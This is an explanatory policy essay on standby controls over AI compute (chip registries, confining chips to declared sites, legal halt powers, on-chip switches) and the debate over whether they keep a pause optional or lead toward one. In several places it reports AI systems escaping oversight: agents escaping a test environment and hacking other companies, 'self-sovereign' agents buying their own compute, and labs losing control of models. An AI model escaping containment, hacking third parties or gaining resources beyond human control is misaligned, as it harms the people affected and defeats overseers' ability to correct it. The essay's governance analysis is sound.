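# Whether standby controls on AI compute are a neutral option or a step toward pausing

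## What standby controls on AI compute are and which ones exist

Standby controls on AI compute are measures that a government adopts now so it could enforce a halt to frontier AI development later. AI compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and frontier AI development is the work of making more capable ones. A halt is an enforced stop to some or all of that work, and a pause is a halt that its backers intend to lift. Measures under discussion include an official list of who owns advanced AI chips, rules that confine the chips to known sites, a law that lets officials order a halt, and devices that can shut the chips off.

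Supporters say that standby controls on AI compute only keep a choice open. Others doubt that the controls would go unused. Some of these doubters, including both people who want a pause and people who dread one, think the controls would bring a pause closer. Others expect the controls mostly to protect the largest AI companies, or expect governments to end up using them for unrelated purposes. Much of this argument goes wrong early because people use "compute controls" to mean quite different things, and because most of those things do not exist yet.

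### Why a halt would run through chips

Officials who wanted to stop frontier development would need to control something they could find and count, and chips are easier to control than people or software. Researchers can change employers or countries, and software is even harder to control because anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of chips, linked by fast networks so that they work as one machine. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

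The data centers are also hard to hide. A current AI chip draws very roughly 2 kilowatts, counting cooling and networking, so a site with a 400-megawatt power connection can hold about 200,000 of them. Building such a site requires a utility company, a substation and a long period of construction that is visible in satellite images.

Controlling chips is still an imperfect way to control AI. The same chips that train a new model also answer customers' questions, so an official can know where the chips are without knowing what their owner is doing with them. Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability, so a threshold that looks strict today will look loose in a few years. Smugglers also get chips past controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers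 with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### Four layers that the debate runs together

Proposals for standby controls differ a lot in what they would change right after adoption, when no halt is expected.

The first kind of standby control collects information. One example is a chip registry, an official record of who owns advanced AI chips and where they are. Owners have to fill in forms, but no chips move and no training runs stop when the registry starts. It may have effects later, depending on who reads it and why. A registry is harder to build if a government starts late, because chips change hands and officials then have to reconstruct years of sales and resales.

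Consolidation, a structural control, means moving or confining chips to a limited number of declared data centers that inspectors can enter. It restricts chip owners immediately, even if nobody has ordered a halt. Suppose nobody may run more than 1,000 advanced chips outside a declared site, and a university has 2,000 in its own building. The university must either declare the building and accept the security and inspection that involves, or sell the chips and rent time from a company that operates a declared site. A government can delete a list more easily than it can undo consolidation, because leases and power contracts run for years.

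Authority means a legal power to order a halt. Adopting it settles who may decide, on what grounds and how quickly, but changes nothing inside a data center. Outsiders will still respond to it. For example, a bank that lends against a new data center will want to know who repays the loan if the chips are shut off. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would create such powers.

Another kind of standby control is a switch, a technical means of stopping chips. A chip might need a new license code every few weeks to keep running, or it might respond to a remote command. The crudest switch is the breaker at the substation. Chips run as before when a switch is first introduced. But license codes make the owner depend on whoever issues them, and a thief who stole the issuing keys could control the chips as the government could.

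The layers can partly substitute for one another. An official with a legal order and the cooperation of the power companies would hardly need a switch on each chip if all the relevant chips were in forty declared buildings. If the chips were scattered across thousands of rooms, the order would have little effect unless the chips themselves could enforce it. A registry without legal power behind it only records where the chips are. Without a registry, legal power reaches only the companies already known to have them. At the frontier, that might cover most of what matters, at least for a while, because there are few leading developers and their largest sites are known.

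So a person can favor a registry and oppose consolidation without contradiction, or accept a legal power but reject on-chip switches because of the security risk. Whether standby controls are neutral depends on which layer is meant.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter requests

The best-known request for preparation of this sort is "Pacing the Frontier," a short public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, published on 28 July 2026. The AI commentator thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society "may need the option to buy time." Competition keeps any one company or country from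 slowing down alone, a problem reflected in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories therefore want the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

The list of signatories grew quickly. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication and counted 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. thezvi gave 1,224 a day later, and Simon Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic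 employees are the largest group. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The letter's wording separates building tools from using them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as one for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary." The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. thezvi draws the distinction most sharply, interpreting the letter as a request for mechanisms for future coordination and no change of speed now. In the letter itself, the distinction rests on the words "may" and "option."

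That restraint let people with different expectations sign the same document. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan for carrying one out. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future. Another OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, holds that survival requires coordinating to slow down. A fourth, who posts as viemccoy, signed while promising to fight against a permanent pause. Ball wants the tools available in case they are needed, while Gao sees them as the first step of a plan. These comments, all in thezvi's collection, matter to the dispute over neutrality because some of the people asking for the option already want to use it.

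The letter does not mention chips, registries or data centers. A person could sign it with a treaty in mind, or mandatory disclosure of training runs, or a method that nobody has invented yet. Anyone who cites the letter in support of a chip registry is therefore adding an inference of their own, though a natural one, since there is little else an enforcer could count.

"Pacing" also covers more than halting. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines it as controlling when developers in a particular country, or worldwide, build AIs above a set level of capability. By that definition, a halt is an extreme form of pacing, and a rule that delayed the next generation of models by two months would also count. The group also suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international agreement, whereas the letter calls for an international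 effort.

### What exists in December 2026

Most of what a government could build on today comes from export controls written with China in mind. The most detailed rule is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. It took effect when it was published on 15 January 2026.

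The bureau loosened its restriction on selling certain chips to buyers in China and Macau. It used to presume that it would refuse a license, and now it decides case by case. The change covers chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is essentially trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives roughly 15,800, so it qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score around 36,000 and do not.

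In return for the easier review, an exporter has to hand over a good deal of information and accept several checks:

- It must show that American customers will not have to wait for their own orders, and that the total sent to China and Macau stays at or below half of what customers in the United States have received of the same chip.
- It must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and how it physically secures the site.
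- It must list any intended remote users, meaning those who would rent the chips over the internet, who are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless the bureau agrees.

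This is only a small step toward a registry. The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more license applications a year, so it gains files on a modest number of deals. The laboratory checks how fast a chip is but doesn't track where the chip ends up. Exporters report the total number of units of the same model they have shipped inside the United States, without owners or addresses. According to Faisal, Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, so the bureau may not be adding many files.

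The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue the rule without advance notice or a public comment period. The bureau can also withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, and exporters who rely on that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. An agency with these powers can stop chips from crossing a border more or less overnight. But a company that trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns does not appear to be exporting anything. The rule was also not intended to slow frontier AI development. In the bureau's press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the sales as good for the American technology industry.

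Congress may soon add a duty to track exported chips through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The act is one of three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the plan on 3 December 2026, according to Politico, as cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, Faisal reported. The other two bills would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law as of 4 December, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

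How much information the Chip Security Act would produce depends on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have to require within a year of enactment that covered chips abroad have a "chip security mechanism" capable of showing whether someone has diverted them. Either periodic on-site audits or location signals from the chip would satisfy the definition. Rehman, who disclaims any legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean "unannounced," and that an owner with something to hide could move it before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and it would apply with more force to a halt, when owners would have a much stronger motive to hide chips. The options also include company attestations, according to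 Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so the same statute could yield anything from paperwork to live location data.

The live version works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip answers, and the server measures the delay. A short delay proves that the chip is close, because no signal travels faster than light, but a long delay proves little, because the reply may just have been slow. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of a third of a millisecond puts the chip within about 20 miles of the server. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged this method, backed by physical inspections, to be the most robust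 and feasible approach, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost." They also warned that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. Its accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which attributes the figure to CSET. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

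One of CSET's recommendations is to make a single body responsible for knowing where each exported chip is meant to be, even after it changes hands several times. This would in effect be a chip registry, though only for exports, which goes further than the debate about smuggling suggests.

Accounts differ on whether the industry thinks any of this can be done. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America noted that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the second account rests on Foster's word.

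However, Nvidia's later conduct fits it. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia also said it would apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to its chips. Those rules took effect on 19 November, according to the news digest *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (AiSeek, 2026). That date is somewhat uncertain, because the digest's headline confuses the timing of the software. The software can identify individual chips and their locations, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. A single 400-megawatt site can hold twice that number. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

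The closest the United States has come to a register of its large data centers was a reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any very large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data center, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The January 2026 export rule does not restore the reporting requirement, and the location requirement in the Chip Security Act applies only to chips abroad.

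### The missing layers and the question they raise

Nearly everything on this list belongs to the information layer and concerns chips that have left the country. Many of the largest clusters are in the United States, so the gap is widest where a halt would matter most. None of these measures confines American chips to declared sites, although economies of scale have already pushed many of them into very large buildings. None gives an official the power to stop a training run in the United States. The Chip Security Act describes a mechanism for finding chips, and its definition of that mechanism does not mention turning them off.

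The dispute is therefore mostly about additions, and each addition deserves the same test. Let D be the case in which frontier AI has become dangerous enough to justify a halt, and H the event that a government orders one. Adopting a layer could raise P(H | D), the probability of a halt when the danger is real. It could also raise P(H | not D), the probability of a halt when the danger is not real. People who call the controls neutral need to show that P(H | not D) stays about the same. They can't claim that the overall probability of a halt is unchanged, because making something feasible nearly always makes it more likely. People who expect momentum, the tendency of a control once built to raise the chance of a halt whatever the evidence of danger, predict that P(H | not D) will rise.

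Each layer should be assessed separately on whether adopting it changes the probability of a later halt, how well that halt works, or who benefits. A layer might not change the probability of a halt but still determine how much development the halt stops, how fast it does so, and whether anyone can end it cleanly. A layer might also benefit some companies or governments, and consolidation could do that even if no halt ever comes.

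## The case that the controls only keep a halt possible

Among supporters of standby controls, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, comes closest to setting out the whole argument in one place. In her comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, one of 70 that akrolsmir copied, she calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and says the world may never need it. But she argues that pacing "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis," so researchers should design and test the tools beforehand. She writes that building the capacity is "not the same as deciding when, or whether ..."

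Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A halt, or something close to one, may become necessary.
2. The means of enforcing it take years to build.
3. Building them commits nobody to using them.
4. A halt that governments improvised in a crisis would be worse than one they had prepared.
5. So governments should build the means now and decide later.

Some people support the conclusion without relying on the whole argument. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter because he wants a plan. He wrote that going without one "would be negligent," in a comment reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A plan requires far less than a registry, and Ball's reason doesn't by itself justify moving any chips. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, expects any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful.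 He signed because he would rather see a planned attempt than a sudden reaction to a crisis, so his support rests almost entirely on the fourth premise.

### A halt may become necessary

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from the AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that he later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) paired his remark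 with an essay by Ball about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, beyond human control.

Anthropic has also published data on how fast AI is taking over AI research. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, two human researchers spent about a week closing 23 percent of the gap between a weak baseline and the best achievable result. Claude agents closed 97 percent. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

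These figures measure speed and don't by themselves establish danger. In an August 2026 report on the letter's claims, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid automation of AI research, but concluded that the case for serious risk rests more on qualitative arguments. Even so, the premise is only about what may happen. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who also signed the letter, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that anyone who admits that humanity's survival might realistically depend on restraint, and still rejects restraint, has in effect a plan to die. He calls the case for "building the brakes" quite strong in an idealized form, and says the hard questions are about what governments could do in practice.

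OpenAI's pause also shows that a company can stop itself without government tools. Standby controls matter for stopping several companies at once. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would take agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries." The first premise should therefore be that a halt across companies, and probably across borders, may become necessary.

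### How long the means take to build

David Manheim made an early version of the lead-time argument in 2023. He thought nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, let alone enforce one, so he wanted governments to start with monitoring. Every group that developed or used models larger than GPT-3 would report on its training data, intended applications and expected capabilities. Governments would also track compute. He argued that this would be useful even without a moratorium, because officials cannot enforce existing laws against people they cannot identify.

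Today the slowest part to build is verification, or checking what someone else's AI chips are doing. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it, according to the Institute for Progress, and most of the promising methods don't yet have working prototypes. One method uses meters on a data center's power supply to infer whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Another reruns a small sample of the computations and compares the results. Nobody knows yet whether the meters would still work if an owner made training look like answering customers.

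The institute thinks a halt inside one country may be enforceable today through the threat of legal action, without new technology. Legislators would therefore have more to do than engineers. Felstead (2026) warned that companies that agreed among themselves to stop might break antitrust law, so even a voluntary pause may need legal protection first.

Legal work can be slow too. Under President Biden's reporting order of October 2023, officials began collecting information through emergency industrial powers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would only have created a duty to file reports, but officials had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, fifteen months after it was issued.

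The companies' own timetables suggest there is little time to put the controls in place. Altman has said he wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI might be only one or two years from building its successor. A government that began work on the controls in January 2027 would have fourteen months before Altman's date.

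Controls adopted early can become outdated, a drawback that supporters mention less often. The institute estimates that training efficiency may be improving tenfold a year or faster. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years, and a registry limited to owners of 10,000 chips or more would miss a developer who owned only that many. Manheim's threshold has also become outdated. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a rule that started there would now cover a great many models that don't matter to anyone planning a halt. Officials can lower a chip threshold as training comes to need fewer chips, but the registry would then include more and more owners who have nothing to do with frontier models.

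So the second premise holds for an international halt and for any limit that depends on knowing what chips are doing. It is weaker for a blunt domestic halt, which needs a legal order and the addresses of a few dozen buildings.

### The narrower option that the Institute for Progress wants

The institute would first use its preparations to pace automated AI research, not to halt it. Under its interpretation of pacing, officials would specify which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research and into other work, which could include serving existing models more widely or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

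The people behind the proposal have doubts about it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, wrote that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially since governments might regulate badly. They therefore want any measure taken now to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
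- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not set up a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

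Only one of the 23 recommendations, "maintain visibility into sales of US chips," amounts to a chip registry. Chipmakers would keep track of their customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would gather those records into a registry. Two others would add information about chips abroad. In one, intelligence agencies would look for large foreign data centers, and in the other, Congress would pass the Chip Security Act.

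The institute recommends one pilot data center fitted with verification equipment and one highly secure government cluster, but it would leave everyone else's chips where they are, so none of this amounts to consolidation. It also wants Congress to make data centers easier to build. None of its recommendations would put a switch on a chip or give an official the power to order a halt. Crossing one of its thresholds would only prompt officials to consider moving resources.

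The registry easily meets the third criterion, because a record of chip owners helps catch smugglers even if frontier AI turns out to be harmless. It fits the first less well, because it lists every large buyer, including companies that only run finished models for customers. The institute doesn't specify who may read the records or for what purpose, so it is unclear whether the registry meets the fifth.

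Consolidation does worse by the same standards. Chip owners bear its costs from the first day, whether or not the danger ever arrives. Those who sell their chips have to rent computing power from the companies that operate declared sites, which is the kind of concentration the fifth criterion is meant to guard against. A switch could itself be misused or stolen. The institute's case for low-regret preparation therefore gives little support to consolidation or a switch, and the institute doesn't claim that it does.

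These tools are also poorly suited to the pacing that the institute prefers. A registry would not show a company moving 50,000 chips from research to customer service, and checking for such a move requires verification technology that barely exists. A government's options therefore depend on which tools it builds first. If it started with the registry, the consolidated sites and the switches, it could stop chips but not check how they are used. The institute warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing."

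### What unprepared governments do

Luke Drago, who works at the AI company Thinking Machines, thinks many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power. He signed the letter anyway, because "inventing it in a crisis is a sure way to get a bad mechanism."

If serious risks appear, the institute expects voters to demand action and politicians to choose a blunt measure, such as a ban on new data centers. New York has already paused permits for new data centers of the largest kind, fourteen states are considering moratoria, and several US senators have proposed federal ones. A ban on new data centers would be a poor way to stop frontier AI, because companies could keep training in the ones they already have, while anyone who needed new capacity for ordinary purposes would have to wait.

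These bans are good evidence that governments use whatever measures are available, but weaker evidence that standby controls would stop them from doing so, because much of the opposition is local. To address that opposition, the institute recommends payments to host communities, guaranteed tax revenue and protection for electricity customers, none of which a chip registry would help with.

Governments sometimes improvise more successfully. In 2026, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back once the company had promised extra safeguards, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounted in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026). The government had no chip registry or switch to help it. But the ban only kept one American company's product off the market, which is much easier than stopping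 several companies in different countries from training. The fourth premise still looks sound for an international halt. The institute judges that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centers down.

### Whether building commits anyone

The institute does not argue that the present state of automation justifies pacing, and it does not ask the government to commit to any particular set of guidelines. Manheim, by contrast, wanted every country to immediately pass a law that, starting in 2025, would ban training or deploying models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. His ban would take effect without further action, while the institute's approach would require officials to act before anything happened. The same registry could support either approach, so whether the controls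 commit anyone depends largely on the law around them.

Public discussion doesn't always distinguish between keeping a pause possible and calling for one. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause," and the Internet Governance Project titled a critical commentary *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). When the employees' letter came out in July, ABC7 Los Angeles ran a wire story headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic partly invited this reading, since the same passage adds that slowing AI down, if it could work, "would likely be a good thing." Headlines don't bind governments, but these suggest that officials who build the controls will struggle to persuade people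 that they haven't already decided to use them.

Even a law that leaves officials entirely free to refuse a halt would not rule out momentum.

### Whether the early steps are reversible

If building the controls turned out to be a mistake, supporters could answer that governments can undo it. Alexander relies on this answer in his essay defending Plan A, a proposal from AI Futures for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. Plan A goes much further than the institute's list. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centers would have to be very secure. Eventually the chips would run software that let either government halt them at any time, with cruder switches in place until that software was ready.

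Critics called this Orwellian. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way, with registered factories and inspected pharmacies, and that most people outside the business are unaffected. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. The guesses behind that estimate vary widely: his own was 40th to 75th, a chip expert's was 20th to 95th, and Claude Fable's was 60th to 97th.

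He expects chips to cost perhaps a few percent more, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year. At that pace, a month's decline would cancel a 3 percent rise. The comparison with pharmacies does make "dystopia" seem like the wrong word for a registry. It applies less well to switches, since no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

Alexander also notes that the Trump administration's January 2026 chip rules drew almost no protest, and says they go a substantial fraction of the way to Plan A. That overstates how far they go, since they cover only exports to China and Macau.

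To people who think all this is premature, he answers that nobody expects Plan A to pass soon. Plan A's own scenario has it politically out of reach until 2028 or 2029. In the meantime, he wants governments to take "low-risk, reversible steps" that prepare for decisive ones. He does not list the steps or explain how anyone would reverse them. His examples are of lasting regulation that people can live with, and none of them includes a reversal. The Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, is still in force, and the essay opens with an anecdote about a regulatory framework that had governed eggs or milk for fifty years.

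Plan A is designed to be hard to leave once it is complete. Alexander explains that neither side should be able to defect even if it wants to. That is sensible in a treaty between rivals, but it means the plan stops being reversible at some point between the first registry and the last switch, and he doesn't say when. The 2028 date also fits poorly with the lead-time argument, because if the controls take years to build, most of that work has to happen during the supposedly reversible phase.

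There is some evidence that registries and reporting rules can be reversed, since Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement and the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its own China restriction. Neither case is a hard test, because the reporting requirement had left little to dismantle and the bureau kept its licensing system. Deleting a registry would also not delete any copies that foreign spies had already made.

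Neither Alexander nor the institute offers an example of a government undoing consolidation or removing switches. Repealing a consolidation rule would not return the chips that a university had already sold. Every chip sold while a law required switches would still have one after the law was repealed, and the owners would have to trust that nobody had kept a key.

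## The case that the controls lead toward a pause, from those who want one and those who fear one

Some of the strongest supporters of standby controls expect them to be used. They believe frontier AI development has to stop, and they see building the controls as the first step toward stopping it. Some of the strongest opponents also expect the controls to lead to a pause, and they oppose them because they fear one.

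### The Off Switch that leads into a Halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest account of the sequence. It is a research agenda from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The team thinks human extinction is the likely result if anyone uses anything like present methods to build AI much smarter than people.

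They use "Off Switch" to mean all the technical, legal and institutional systems that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. These include registries, inspections and legal powers as well as devices that shut off chips. A "Halt" is the worldwide moratorium itself. In the scenario they favor, governments build the Off Switch first, and it later "leads into" a Halt.

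Barnett and Scher's main request to governments sounds like the option-value argument. They want humanity to "preserve the option to halt," and they add that building the Off Switch does not mean shutting anything down at once. But their reasons differ from those of Dean Ball, the OpenAI signatory who wants a plan in case a slowdown proves necessary. Barnett and Scher already think a Halt is the best protection against losing control of AI, and they ask only for the option for now because they see too little political will for the Halt itself.

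They expect a Halt to unfold in stages. An emergency, such as an AI system escaping from its developer, might come first and push governments to act. A pause of months or years would follow, to buy time to build lasting institutions, and then a moratorium of years or decades.

MIRI leaves open who would press the Off Switch, with the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states all as candidates. It also lists the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers as an unsolved research question. But it is firm that if the authority acts too late, humanity loses. A trigger built on that principle has to respond to forecasts, before the danger is plain, so it will sometimes stop work that would have turned out harmless. It accepts a higher P(H | not D), the probability of a halt when the danger is not real, so that it never misses a real danger. That trade is defensible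 for someone with MIRI's beliefs, but it is not neutral.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would do with chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of the treaty in which this sequence would end. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. By common estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the upper limit.

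Members would enforce those limits by finding existing chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, and by tracking new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers would be over that limit.

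An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. Sixteen H100s would then need five years to reach the upper threshold, so a small owner couldn't train a prohibited model in any useful time. They would need only 18 days to reach the lower threshold, so the owner could do a training run that requires approval without an inspector knowing.

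In this draft, governments register and consolidate chips to carry out a decision they have already made. The physical measures are much the same as those others propose to keep on standby. Once officials know where the chips are, have confined them to declared sites and have inspectors inside, they could move from standby to a halt just by changing the permitted size of a training run. Supporters of the option would say this is why it is worth having. It also means an outsider could not tell from the equipment whether a government was building a standby regime or working toward a halt. Scher and colleagues map out stages by which governments could work up to the full agreement, and an early stage could look like a freestanding chip registry.

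Chip controls alone would not achieve the Halt MIRI wants, however. Developers could keep making AI more capable by improving their methods, so the draft also bans research that advances frontier AI or would help people evade verification. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved techniques, and governments would interview researchers. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Even a full set of standby controls on chips would include none of these measures on research.

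The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions for lifting them might include an alignment science with a track record of several years, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The drafters think that could take decades.

### People who would press the button today

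PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international ban on building superintelligent AI, and it uses the language of preparation more loosely than MIRI does. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* acknowledges that some people think it is too early to press the button, adding in parentheses that the group disagrees. It then argues that the larger number of people who would accept a pause if development went too fast should want a button to exist.

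Under PauseAI's plan, governments would commission firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, and force chip designers to adopt it. Anyone who wanted to use a chip beyond a set amount would need a license from a single body, which would also hold the cryptographic keys. Officials would list every company and data center that owns AI chips, telephone them, and later get them to install the new firmware. This bears on the dispute over neutrality because most defenders of a chip registry consider it useful on its own, while PauseAI would use it to get the controls installed.

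PauseAI holds that the chance of catastrophe is already large enough to justify a pause now, and that stopping early would leave room for imperfect enforcement and unexpected breakthroughs. Its pause would be of "indeterminate length," ending only when there is good enough consensus that people know how to align AI systems, however powerful they become.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went through the "Pacing the Frontier" letter clause by clause when it came out in July 2026. He called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20 percent chance of destroying civilization or one above 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumes that the technology is basically good and needs a little care. He thought readers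 would take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing today's security failures, while signatories would mean preventing machines from replacing humanity. He thought "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He concluded that "pace" was a weasel word.

In Soares's own version of the central clause, which thezvi reproduced, society "may need the option to stop" before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Soares kept both "may" and "option," but he objects that the letter hides what the option is for. thezvi agreed with the rewrite on its merits but defended the ambiguity as deliberate, because many signatories would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop." That defense is reasonable as politics, but in making it thezvi concedes that much of the support for the option depends on not saying how people might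 use it.

Within weeks of the letter requesting standby controls, and before anyone had built them, Senator Bernie Sanders used the request to argue for an immediate pause. In August 2026, thezvi reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He described the signatories of the earlier letter as having called for "a pause button" and cited recent incidents in which companies lost control of their models. He demanded that the companies pause immediately and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if they didn't. Sanders had already backed a moratorium on data centers before the request, though, so it probably changed his arguments more than his opinion.

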